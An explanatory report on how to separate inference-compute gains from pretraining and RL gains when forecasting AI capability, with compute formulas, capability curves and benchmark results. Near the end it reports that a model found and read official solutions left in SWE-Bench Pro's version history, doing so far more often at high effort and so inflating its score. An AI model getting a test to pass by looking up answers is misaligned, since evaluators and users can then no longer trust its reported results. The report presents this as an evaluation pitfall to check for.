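# Separating Inference-Time Compute Gains from Base-Model Gains in AI Capability Forecasting

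## The three kinds of compute behind a performance jump

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Building and running such a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, known as compute. Pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and running the finished model on a task all use compute, and using more at any of these stages can raise the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. When a new model beats its predecessor, the scores alone therefore don't show which kind of compute grew. This matters for forecasts of AI progress and for laws with thresholds based on training compute.

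### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Training software compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting model is called the base model. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, for example, pretrained the larger of its two newest models on 30 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

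Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. It includes fine-tuning on worked examples, and it includes RL, in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a simple version. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward r for a correct result and for keeping to the required format, and the update favoured answers that beat the average of their group:

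advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the compute a trained model uses on a task. A user can increase it by letting the model write more before it answers, by drawing many answers and choosing among them, or by letting the model take more steps with tools. None of these changes the model's parameters. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that users can also adjust the amount for each task, which is not possible with training compute.

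OpenAI used RL to train o1, announced in September 2024, to make good use of a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on AIME rose both with more RL and with more thinking time. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. All three o1 figures come from the same model, so its lead over GPT-4o was 62, 71 or 81 percentage points depending on how much inference compute was used.

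The link between RL and inference compute also appears during training. In DeepSeek's run, answers grew steadily longer as scores rose. At step 8,200, the team doubled the cap on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Xiaomi saw a similar pattern in 2026. RL raised its larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6, and token use rose too, even though the reward system penalized successful attempts that were longer than necessary. A before-and-after comparison of an RL run will therefore usually include some inference scaling, whether or not the developer intended it.

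### Counting the operations

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives both from the matrix multiplications inside a transformer, the standard design for language models. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training also has to work out how every parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about 4 more. Hence:

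training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

If a developer trains on the same data several times, each pass counts, as in *Estimation*, the method the research organisation Epoch AI uses for its database of models. Both formulas use the active parameter count because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. Xiaomi's larger model has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion per token. Its pretraining comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, and using the total parameter count would give a figure 24 times too high.

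Both formulas apply to RL, because the model first generates attempts and then learns from them. If every generated token is used in one update, the total is about 8 operations per active parameter per token.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its RL stage generates 2 trillion tokens, roughly what Epoch AI estimated in 2025 for DeepSeek-R1, and a user then gives the model a task that takes 10 million tokens.

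| Compute | Calculation | Operations | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | once |
| RL | 8 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^24 | once |
| Inference | 2 × 10^11 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 | every task |

One task uses very little compute compared with the training run, but 4.5 million such tasks use as much as all of pretraining, and a popular model can reach that number quickly. It follows from the formulas that total inference compute equals pretraining compute once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

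Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention's share of the compute grows with the length of the text in view. How To Scale Your Model estimates that, for a model about 8,000 units wide, attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 64,000 tokens. By the same ratio, it takes roughly fifteen times as much as everything else at a million tokens, so the simple formula can badly underestimate the compute for long agent tasks. Some designs avoid most of this extra compute. In Xiaomi's larger model, for example, attention in 60 of the 70 layers covers only the last 128 tokens.

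The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of cost. By the formulas, generating attempts should take a quarter of the operations in RL and learning from them three quarters. In Xiaomi's run, each took about 44% of the cost, and grading the attempts took the rest. The most likely reason is that generation produces one token at a time, which keeps the chips less busy, though discarded attempts would also raise generation's share of the cost.

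### One-off costs, running costs and ceilings

A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every later use, but pays for inference on each task. The philosopher Toby Ord drew on this difference in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). He wrote that RL initially used so little compute that developers could multiply it by 10 or 100 before doubling their total training compute, whereas multiplying the compute behind each answer by as much directly raises the cost of serving customers.

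The first half of that claim holds better for some models than for others. Epoch AI estimated that the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the model it was built from, while the figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 20%. Using ten times as much RL compute on DeepSeek-R1 would have multiplied its total training compute by 2.5.

Ord also wrote that the major companies were starting to spend more compute on serving models than on training them. Whether Anthropic fits this pattern may depend on what counts as training. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports of the company's projections for 2025, gives $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, but the training figure includes research and development. Epoch AI separately found that final training runs made up only a small share of such spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax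 and Z.ai. If Anthropic is similar, its inference spending was well above the cost of the final runs but below the cost of the research and development that preceded them. A forecaster should decide which costs to count as training before calculating the ratio of training to inference spending.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts that developers cannot spread inference costs the way they spread training costs, but argues that the price of any given level of capability falls fast. Elsewhere Epoch AI estimates the fall at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This is compatible with Ord's position, because Ord is concerned with what the newest capability costs on the day it appears, and Epoch with what the same capability costs a year or two later, and a forecast of who can afford a capability needs both.

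Developers can also trade off training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes how extra training data lets a smaller model match a larger one, so that each use takes less compute. Two Xiaomi models give a rough idea of the tradeoff. The smaller has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 48 trillion tokens, while the larger has 42 billion and was trained on 30 trillion. The smaller model needs about 36% as much compute per token and scored four points lower on DeepSWE, 67.9 to 71.9.

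Each kind of compute has its own limits. Pretraining needs ever more good text and ever larger clusters of chips, and in 2025 Ord judged that its growth had stalled. That judgement is now dated, since the analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems. Version numbers are not a reliable guide to compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model.

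RL compute can grow very fast while it is a small share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that it increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. That pace has to end once RL takes up a large part of all training compute. Epoch AI expected RL compute to then grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year at the time. Suitable problems may run short before that. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also fits RL results with a curve that levels off. In this fit, a given training recipe has a performance ceiling that more compute does not raise.

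The world's stock of chips limits how much compute can go to inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, giving every task a hundred times more tokens would use up three years of growth, even with no new users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand appears to be growing much faster than supply. A laboratory can therefore achieve a very high score with a huge token budget long before it can sell that performance widely.

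### Other causes that look like compute

Better algorithms can raise a score even when all three kinds of compute stay the same. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) lists model design, the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters) and the RL method among the sources of such gains. It tentatively guesses that better algorithms had recently been worth about 4.5 times more training compute each year, more than the growth in compute itself. That figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks.

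Data is harder to classify. A Redwood Research author counts better filtering code as algorithmic progress, but not the labour of building RL tasks by hand, because that work costs money every time and can't be reduced to a few reusable ideas. A large gain can also be hard to attribute, as Xiaomi's report on scaling RL shows. Xiaomi's previous large model scored 19.0 on DeepSWE and its new one scored 71.9, but the new model had already reached 58.4 when the main RL run began. Most of the gain therefore came from some combination of new pretraining, a further stage of training on examples of agents at work, and a short round of fine-tuning. The published scores do not separate the effects of these stages.

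The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and handles repeated attempts. In 2024 OpenAI tested a version of o1 on problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection strategy chose which candidate solutions to submit, and would have scored 156 if they had been chosen at random. The selection strategy therefore added 57 points, which a reader who saw only the final score would credit to the model.

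Finally, test questions can leak into the training data, and the model then recalls answers it appears to work out. A leak into the pretraining text looks like a pretraining gain, and a leak into the RL tasks looks like an RL gain. Researchers can rule this out if they control all the data, but outsiders who test a commercial model don't have that control. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess and made sure no board position appeared in more than one of their pretraining, post-training and test sets.

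### The attribution question

With so many candidates, "how much of the gain came from inference?" needs a precise meaning. The usable version is a counterfactual: what would the new model have scored with one ingredient left at its old level? Write S(P, R, I, O) for the score given pretraining P, reinforcement learning R, inference compute I and everything else O. The contribution of inference is then

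S(P_new, R_new, I_new, O_new) − S(P_new, R_new, I_old, O_new)

and the other ingredients work the same way. Redwood Research's author asked a question of this form in May 2025, when he guessed that a system trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest algorithms "wouldn't be that much worse" than o3. His version puts pretraining and RL together as one quantity of training compute, and it is a judgement without a measurement behind it.

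Contributions defined this way need not add up to the whole jump. Suppose an old model scores 40 and a new one 75, with inference and everything else equal. The new model would score 55 with the old pretraining and 50 with the old RL. Pretraining then contributes 20 points and RL 25, for a total of 45, although the jump is only 35. The total is too high because pretraining and RL make each other more effective, and the gain that depends on both is counted twice.

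Shen and colleagues found this kind of interaction in their chess models, which ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The longer a model was pretrained, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text behaved the same way. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but an analyst who reports shares that add up to exactly 100% has chosen how to assign the gain that depends on both pretraining and RL.

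The counterfactuals also differ greatly in how much they cost to run. An evaluator can hold inference at its old level by rerunning the finished model with a smaller token budget. Holding pretraining at its old level requires repeating the new RL on the old base model, and usually only the developer has both that model and the RL setup.

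## Measuring how scores rise with test-time compute

A capability curve plots a model's score against the inference compute that the evaluator allowed or the model used. Forecasters use it to estimate how many points a larger budget adds and to see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. Both depend on the test setup, sometimes as much as on the model.

### Building a capability curve

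The simplest method is to run the whole benchmark again at each budget, which is expensive. With agents there is a shortcut. The evaluator gives every attempt one large token budget and notes how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its final score. One long run then also gives a result for every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve this way. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. If attempt i ends with score s_i and first reached it after κ_i tokens, its score at budget t is

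S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, otherwise 0

and the curve is the average of S_i(t) over all attempts. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, succeeds after 0.4, 2 and 7 million tokens, and fails twice. The curve is at 0% below 0.4 million tokens, then rises to 20%, to 40% at 2 million and to 60% at 7 million. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the steps.

A curve built this way can never fall, because each attempt keeps its best score. The method also assumes that a model given a small budget would work the same way as it does at the start of a long run. That is doubtful if the model knows its budget. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), runs that hit the token cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16 once the software showed the agent its remaining budget.

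Many models also have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, and an evaluator can run the benchmark once at each level. The horizontal axis should then show the tokens used instead of the setting, because a lower setting can cost more than a higher one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every setting. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort and made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4.

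### One long attempt or many short ones

Serial spending gives a single attempt more tokens, so the model can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Parallel spending starts several independent attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 5%, the chance of solving a task at least once is 40% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The share of a benchmark's tasks solved at least once in k attempts is called pass@k. The formula applies to each task separately, and using a benchmark's average success rate gives the wrong answer. If a model solves half the tasks 10% of the time and the other half never, its average is also 5%, but pass@k reaches only 50% after a hundred attempts, and further attempts don't raise it.

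A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write final accuracy as a product:

final accuracy = P(some candidate is correct) × P(the submission is correct, given that some candidate is)

In one experiment, five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems. Of the 500 resulting sets, 457 contained a correct program. When each model judged its own programs, it submitted a correct one in 376 cases. Choosing the program that passed the most public example tests raised this to 453. Much of the shortfall from self-judging arose because the models often returned no usable choice, and submitting the first available program in those cases raised the count from 376 to 437. Depending on the selection method, the same generated programs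 therefore scored between 8.6 percentage points below a single attempt and 6.8 points above it.

Mathematics problems have no example tests to run. On these problems, the model judge with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right and a majority vote of three answers got 182, a difference that could be chance. Parallel attempts are even harder to use when an agent's actions have real effects, because a user can't discard a failed attempt and start again from the original state.

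In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared serial and parallel uses of test-time compute, testing a version of Google's PaLM 2 on high-school competition mathematics. Revising one answer repeatedly worked better on easier problems, while harder ones needed independent attempts or a search guided by a learned scoring model. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual best-of-N approach with about a quarter of the compute, excluding the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they drew 2,048 answers per question. At equal total compute, the model could beat one about 14 times larger on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped little, and more pretraining was the better use of compute.

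### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

Capability curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports a typical result. AISI and the security company Irregular ran models on their private cyber tasks, with AISI allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the token budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

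The number of tokens needed grows exponentially with the score, even though such a line looks like steady progress. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. Another 25 points at the same rate would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

The straight line comes from the mix of tasks. If the budgets that tasks require are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in budget makes the same number of additional tasks solvable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives evidence of such a spread. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run grew roughly as human working time to the power 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, with wide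 variation around the trend.

The line must flatten at both ends, because the model solves nothing with very little compute and eventually runs out of tasks it can solve. The whole curve is therefore S-shaped, and the straight part is its middle. Repeated guessing produces the same shape. For a task with a 1% chance of success per attempt, the formula gives a 10% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000.

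In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord compared OpenAI's chart for o1 with experiments in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer. Those brute-force curves also looked fairly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. OpenAI's chart had no numbers on its compute axis, so readers could not tell whether o1 reasoned efficiently or merely tried many things. Ord guessed that it did better than brute force, but thought the published data gave little evidence either way.

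He considered a leftward shift of the curve a modest gain, since it cuts the compute needed for each score by only a constant factor, while the compute needed for higher scores still grows exponentially. He saw a steeper slope or a higher plateau as greater progress. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the compute required, which doubles the slope on such a chart.

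Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a way to measure agents against brute force directly. They used 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, where every submission gets a numerical score, and compared results with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Their reference line follows from a short argument. If n + m independent attempts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the n beats the best of the m with probability n/(n + m). An Elo lead of Δ corresponds to a winning probability of 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). Setting the two equal gives

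Δ = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Brute force therefore gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the problem. Several of the four agents tested beat this rate at small budgets, but by 100 million tokens all four had fallen below it in the pooled results. So an agent can improve much faster than brute force early in a run and more slowly later, when fresh attempts would be a better use of the tokens. On one packing puzzle, the agent's rate of improvement fell below that of brute force at 38 million tokens. Splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions on that puzzle scored 264 Elo points higher than using a single session and 355 higher than splitting them into ten.

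### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues published the broadest measurements so far. Their main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions from many fields), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria). Each model made five attempts per task without feedback and five with feedback on whether each submission was correct.

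They also reused AISI data on two cyber tests. The first is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string. The second is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The cap on input and output tokens combined ranged from 5 million per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. The deliberately simple scaffold replaced older material with a summary whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, and it let the model submit up to 999 answers.

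The gains below compare these caps with the high end of typical budgets in published evaluations. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap tested | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
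| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The spreads are almost as large as the gains, so the average gain is a poor guide to any one model's gain. The FrontierMath figures are especially uncertain because the sample has only 12 tasks. The ranking also changes in the last column. TerminalBench gained little mainly because its budget grew by only 37%, and its rate of gain was close to FrontierMath's. HealthBench scores barely changed, although the budget grew more than 600-fold.

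AISI's own summary of the research gives a different figure because it starts from smaller token budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, while the paper starts at 7.3 million and 16 million. For TerminalBench, AISI's starting point is probably closer to normal practice, because 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, and the median limit is 15 minutes. A forecaster who quotes either number should also give the starting budget.

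To see whether a curve was still rising at the end, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Growth is measured in points per tenfold increase in test-time compute, and anything below 1 counts as weak. Growth was above 1 for all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the capture-the-flag suite. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and on HealthBench all six models levelled off within the typical budget.

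The threshold is very sensitive to late successes. On FrontierMath, a model makes 60 attempts under each feedback condition, so one success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points, which gives a slope of 5.5. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, two late successes in 500 attempts are enough to cross the threshold. The finding is convincing where every model shows growth, as on the capture-the-flag suite, but much less so for a single model on FrontierMath.

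In AISI's March tests, a single attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the total adds up because a reliable curve needs many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure starts high, falls as the first successes arrive, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong hopeless runs. In the earlier illustration, if cost is proportional to tokens, a success costs about $8 at 2 million tokens and $33 at 50 million. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible target for a business, but a safety evaluator needs to test larger budgets because a well-funded attacker might pay $33 for a success.

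### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table shows their estimates as the change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

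| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag suite | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |

Reach improved everywhere and reliability almost everywhere, while efficiency was uneven. Newer models solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens, so some efficiency gains could be hidden. But the pattern held when the analysis kept only tasks that every model could solve. The FrontierMath figures may be too high, because newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending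 on the suite, which the averages don't show.

All models had the same budget on a given benchmark, so these gains came from the models and not from extra inference compute. On the capture-the-flag suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models' scores also rose more steeply with extra compute once the models had started to solve tasks. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations and distort time-horizon trends in the same way.

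*EdgeBench* (2026) offers similar evidence. It measured how much agents improved their solutions in two hours and found that this improvement grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of later models' submissions set new best results, so the gain did not come only from submitting more often. However, the test fixes time rather than tokens, so some of the gain could come from faster text generation.

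### The effect of feedback and repeated attempts

Letting a model submit again raised its score on all five main benchmarks, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Telling the model whether its answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

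Even the results without feedback are inflated, because the scoring counts any correct submission, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Feedback is realistic for tasks such as programming, where a user can run the code. Someone with a new research question has no answer key, so the 9-point figure is a better guide for that use, though it is probably still too high.

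McFadyen and colleagues also compared one attempt that used the full budget with ten attempts that used a tenth each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. On those three, ten attempts scored higher than one only when the budget was close to the cap, since each attempt needs millions of tokens to make progress. The benefit was also smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt.

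The HealthBench gain needs particular caution because some of its 28 points are probably grading noise. A language model grades the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger graders had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. Errors of that size can inflate pass@10, which needs only one of ten attempts to score above the threshold of 0.38. The paper argues that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that applies to averages, not to pass@10. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass through grading error about 37% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 99% of the time. The actual errors tend to cluster on particular questions, which weakens the effect.

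### When more reasoning lowers the score

Scores can also fall as a model reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to show this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. One task was to count two objects in a text full of irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when the researchers sorted its answers to each question by length, but not when they asked it for more reasoning. Its errors may therefore have led to the longer answers, since a model that has gone wrong tends to keep writing. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

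Scores on ordinary tests can also fall as reasoning gets longer. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 41% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Its score peaked at 56% with 10,000 tokens and dropped to 53% with 16,000. By then, it was changing almost three right answers to wrong ones for every wrong answer it corrected.

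Yang and colleagues give a formula that explains how this happens. Let p be the accuracy before revision, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy p is below r/(r + d), where r is the fraction of wrong answers it corrects and d is the fraction of right answers it spoils. If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% gains 5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. Revision can therefore hurt a strong model on easy tasks even when it helps the same model on hard ones.

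The evidence on agents is mixed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, though all the comparisons used models from 2025. In tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 office-style workflows without review, but only 55 when the same model reviewed the work after every two turns.

Some apparent declines in score are only noise. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 TerminalBench tasks at high effort but 73 at extra high. At the higher setting, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed, but they ran each task only once per setting. On another benchmark, where they made four runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

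### False plateaus and false gains

A flat or low curve can also come from the test setup, most clearly when the token cap is too small for the task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens completed 1 of 48 construction tasks, because it usually ran out before it had written anything. With twice the budget, it completed 32 of 62, and the energy used per solved task fell at least eightfold. A researcher who tested only budgets below 115,000 tokens would have seen a flat line near zero and might have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

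When a test limits the number of steps, extra test-time compute can even lower a model's score. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested models on computer-use tasks with at most 20 steps. Raising the effort from low to high helped five of ten models and made no clear difference to four, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Repetitive reasoning used up its steps, and it hit the limit in 92% of its failures. Time limits cause similar problems and also penalize a model for running on a slow or busy server.

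Poor context handling also limits how far scores can rise. A model with a 200,000-token context window can't use a budget of 10 million tokens unless the scaffold summarizes or removes older material. But summaries lose information, which may be one reason the agents Liu and colleagues tested scaled no better than brute force after the first few rounds of summarizing.

Agents also stop before their time runs out. On PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to train a small model, several agents quit after two to four hours on average, according to *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (joelbkr), a post by researchers at the evaluation group METR. The researchers had also expected performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, to level off, but it kept rising as they added attempts. Any single attempt did level off over time, so a plateau within one attempt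 does not mean that the model has reached its limit.

The best check is how runs end. If many failed runs reach the budget limit, the evaluator should raise it and test again. In the experiment of McFadyen and colleagues, 34% of TerminalBench runs without feedback used the whole budget, consistent with a curve that was still rising. No HealthBench runs did, because the scaffold stopped every one after it kept submitting essentially the same answer. The flat HealthBench curve therefore shows that these models ran out of new answers under this scaffold, but not what they could achieve with one that pushed them towards different approaches.

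The opposite error, a curve that rises for the wrong reason, is harder to spot. Sun and colleagues noticed that the SWE-Bench Pro test environment could contain the official solution in a project's version history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Part of the apparent gain from extra reasoning came from looking up the answer more often, so evaluators need to read a sample of the successful runs at high effort as well as the failures.

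## Choosing what to hold equal when two models are compared

A fair comparison gives both models the same inference compute, but evaluators can define "the same" in several ways. McFadyen and colleagues gave every model on a benchmark the same number of tokens. An evaluator could instead match arithmetic operations, money spent, elapsed time or the name of an effort setting, and each choice gives the newer model a different amount of compute.

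Suppose an old model scores 40 at its "high" effort setting, which uses 1 million tokens per task. A new model scores 56 at its own "high" setting, which uses 4 million. The new model gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, so it would score 50 with 1 million. Compared with the old model, it has three times as many active parameters, its tokens cost twice as much, and it generates them 1.5 times as fast because it runs on newer chips.

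| Held equal | Tokens for the new model | Its score | Lead over the old model | Points due to extra inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the effort setting | 4 million | 56 | 16 | 0 |
| Elapsed time | 1.5 million | 52 | 12 | 4 |
| Tokens | 1 million | 50 | 10 | 6 |
| Money | 500,000 | 47 | 7 | 9 |
| Operations | 333,000 | 45 | 5 | 11 |

The last column subtracts each score from 56. The announced jump is 16 points in every row, yet inference accounts for none of it, a quarter of it or two-thirds of it, depending on the unit. Changing the unit simply moves the new model along its own capability curve:

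change in score = points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(ratio of token allowances)

At the average slopes McFadyen and colleagues measured, a twofold difference in inference budget changes the score by 3.5 points on FrontierMath and 0.03 points on HealthBench. Where a curve has flattened, the choice of unit hardly affects the scores.

### Tokens and operations

Tokens are the easiest unit to match, because anyone can count and cap them for any model. AISI allowed every model 2.5 million tokens when it estimated time horizons on its cyber tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, in this case 80%. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. The horizons of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above that trend. A bigger token allowance can't explain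 their lead, because the cap was the same for all models, but more computation per token might.

Two models can process the same number of tokens but use very different amounts of computation. Per token, Xiaomi's larger model performs about 2.8 times as many operations as its smaller one. Cost depends on the mix of input and output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so two runs with the same total can differ up to sixfold in cost. Because developers divide text into tokens differently, a million tokens from one company is also a different amount of text from a million tokens from another.

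Ord guesses that scores rise somewhat more slowly with additional tokens once a run exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If he is right, the same budget of 5 million tokens would raise scores less for a model with a window of 200,000 tokens than for one with a window of a million.

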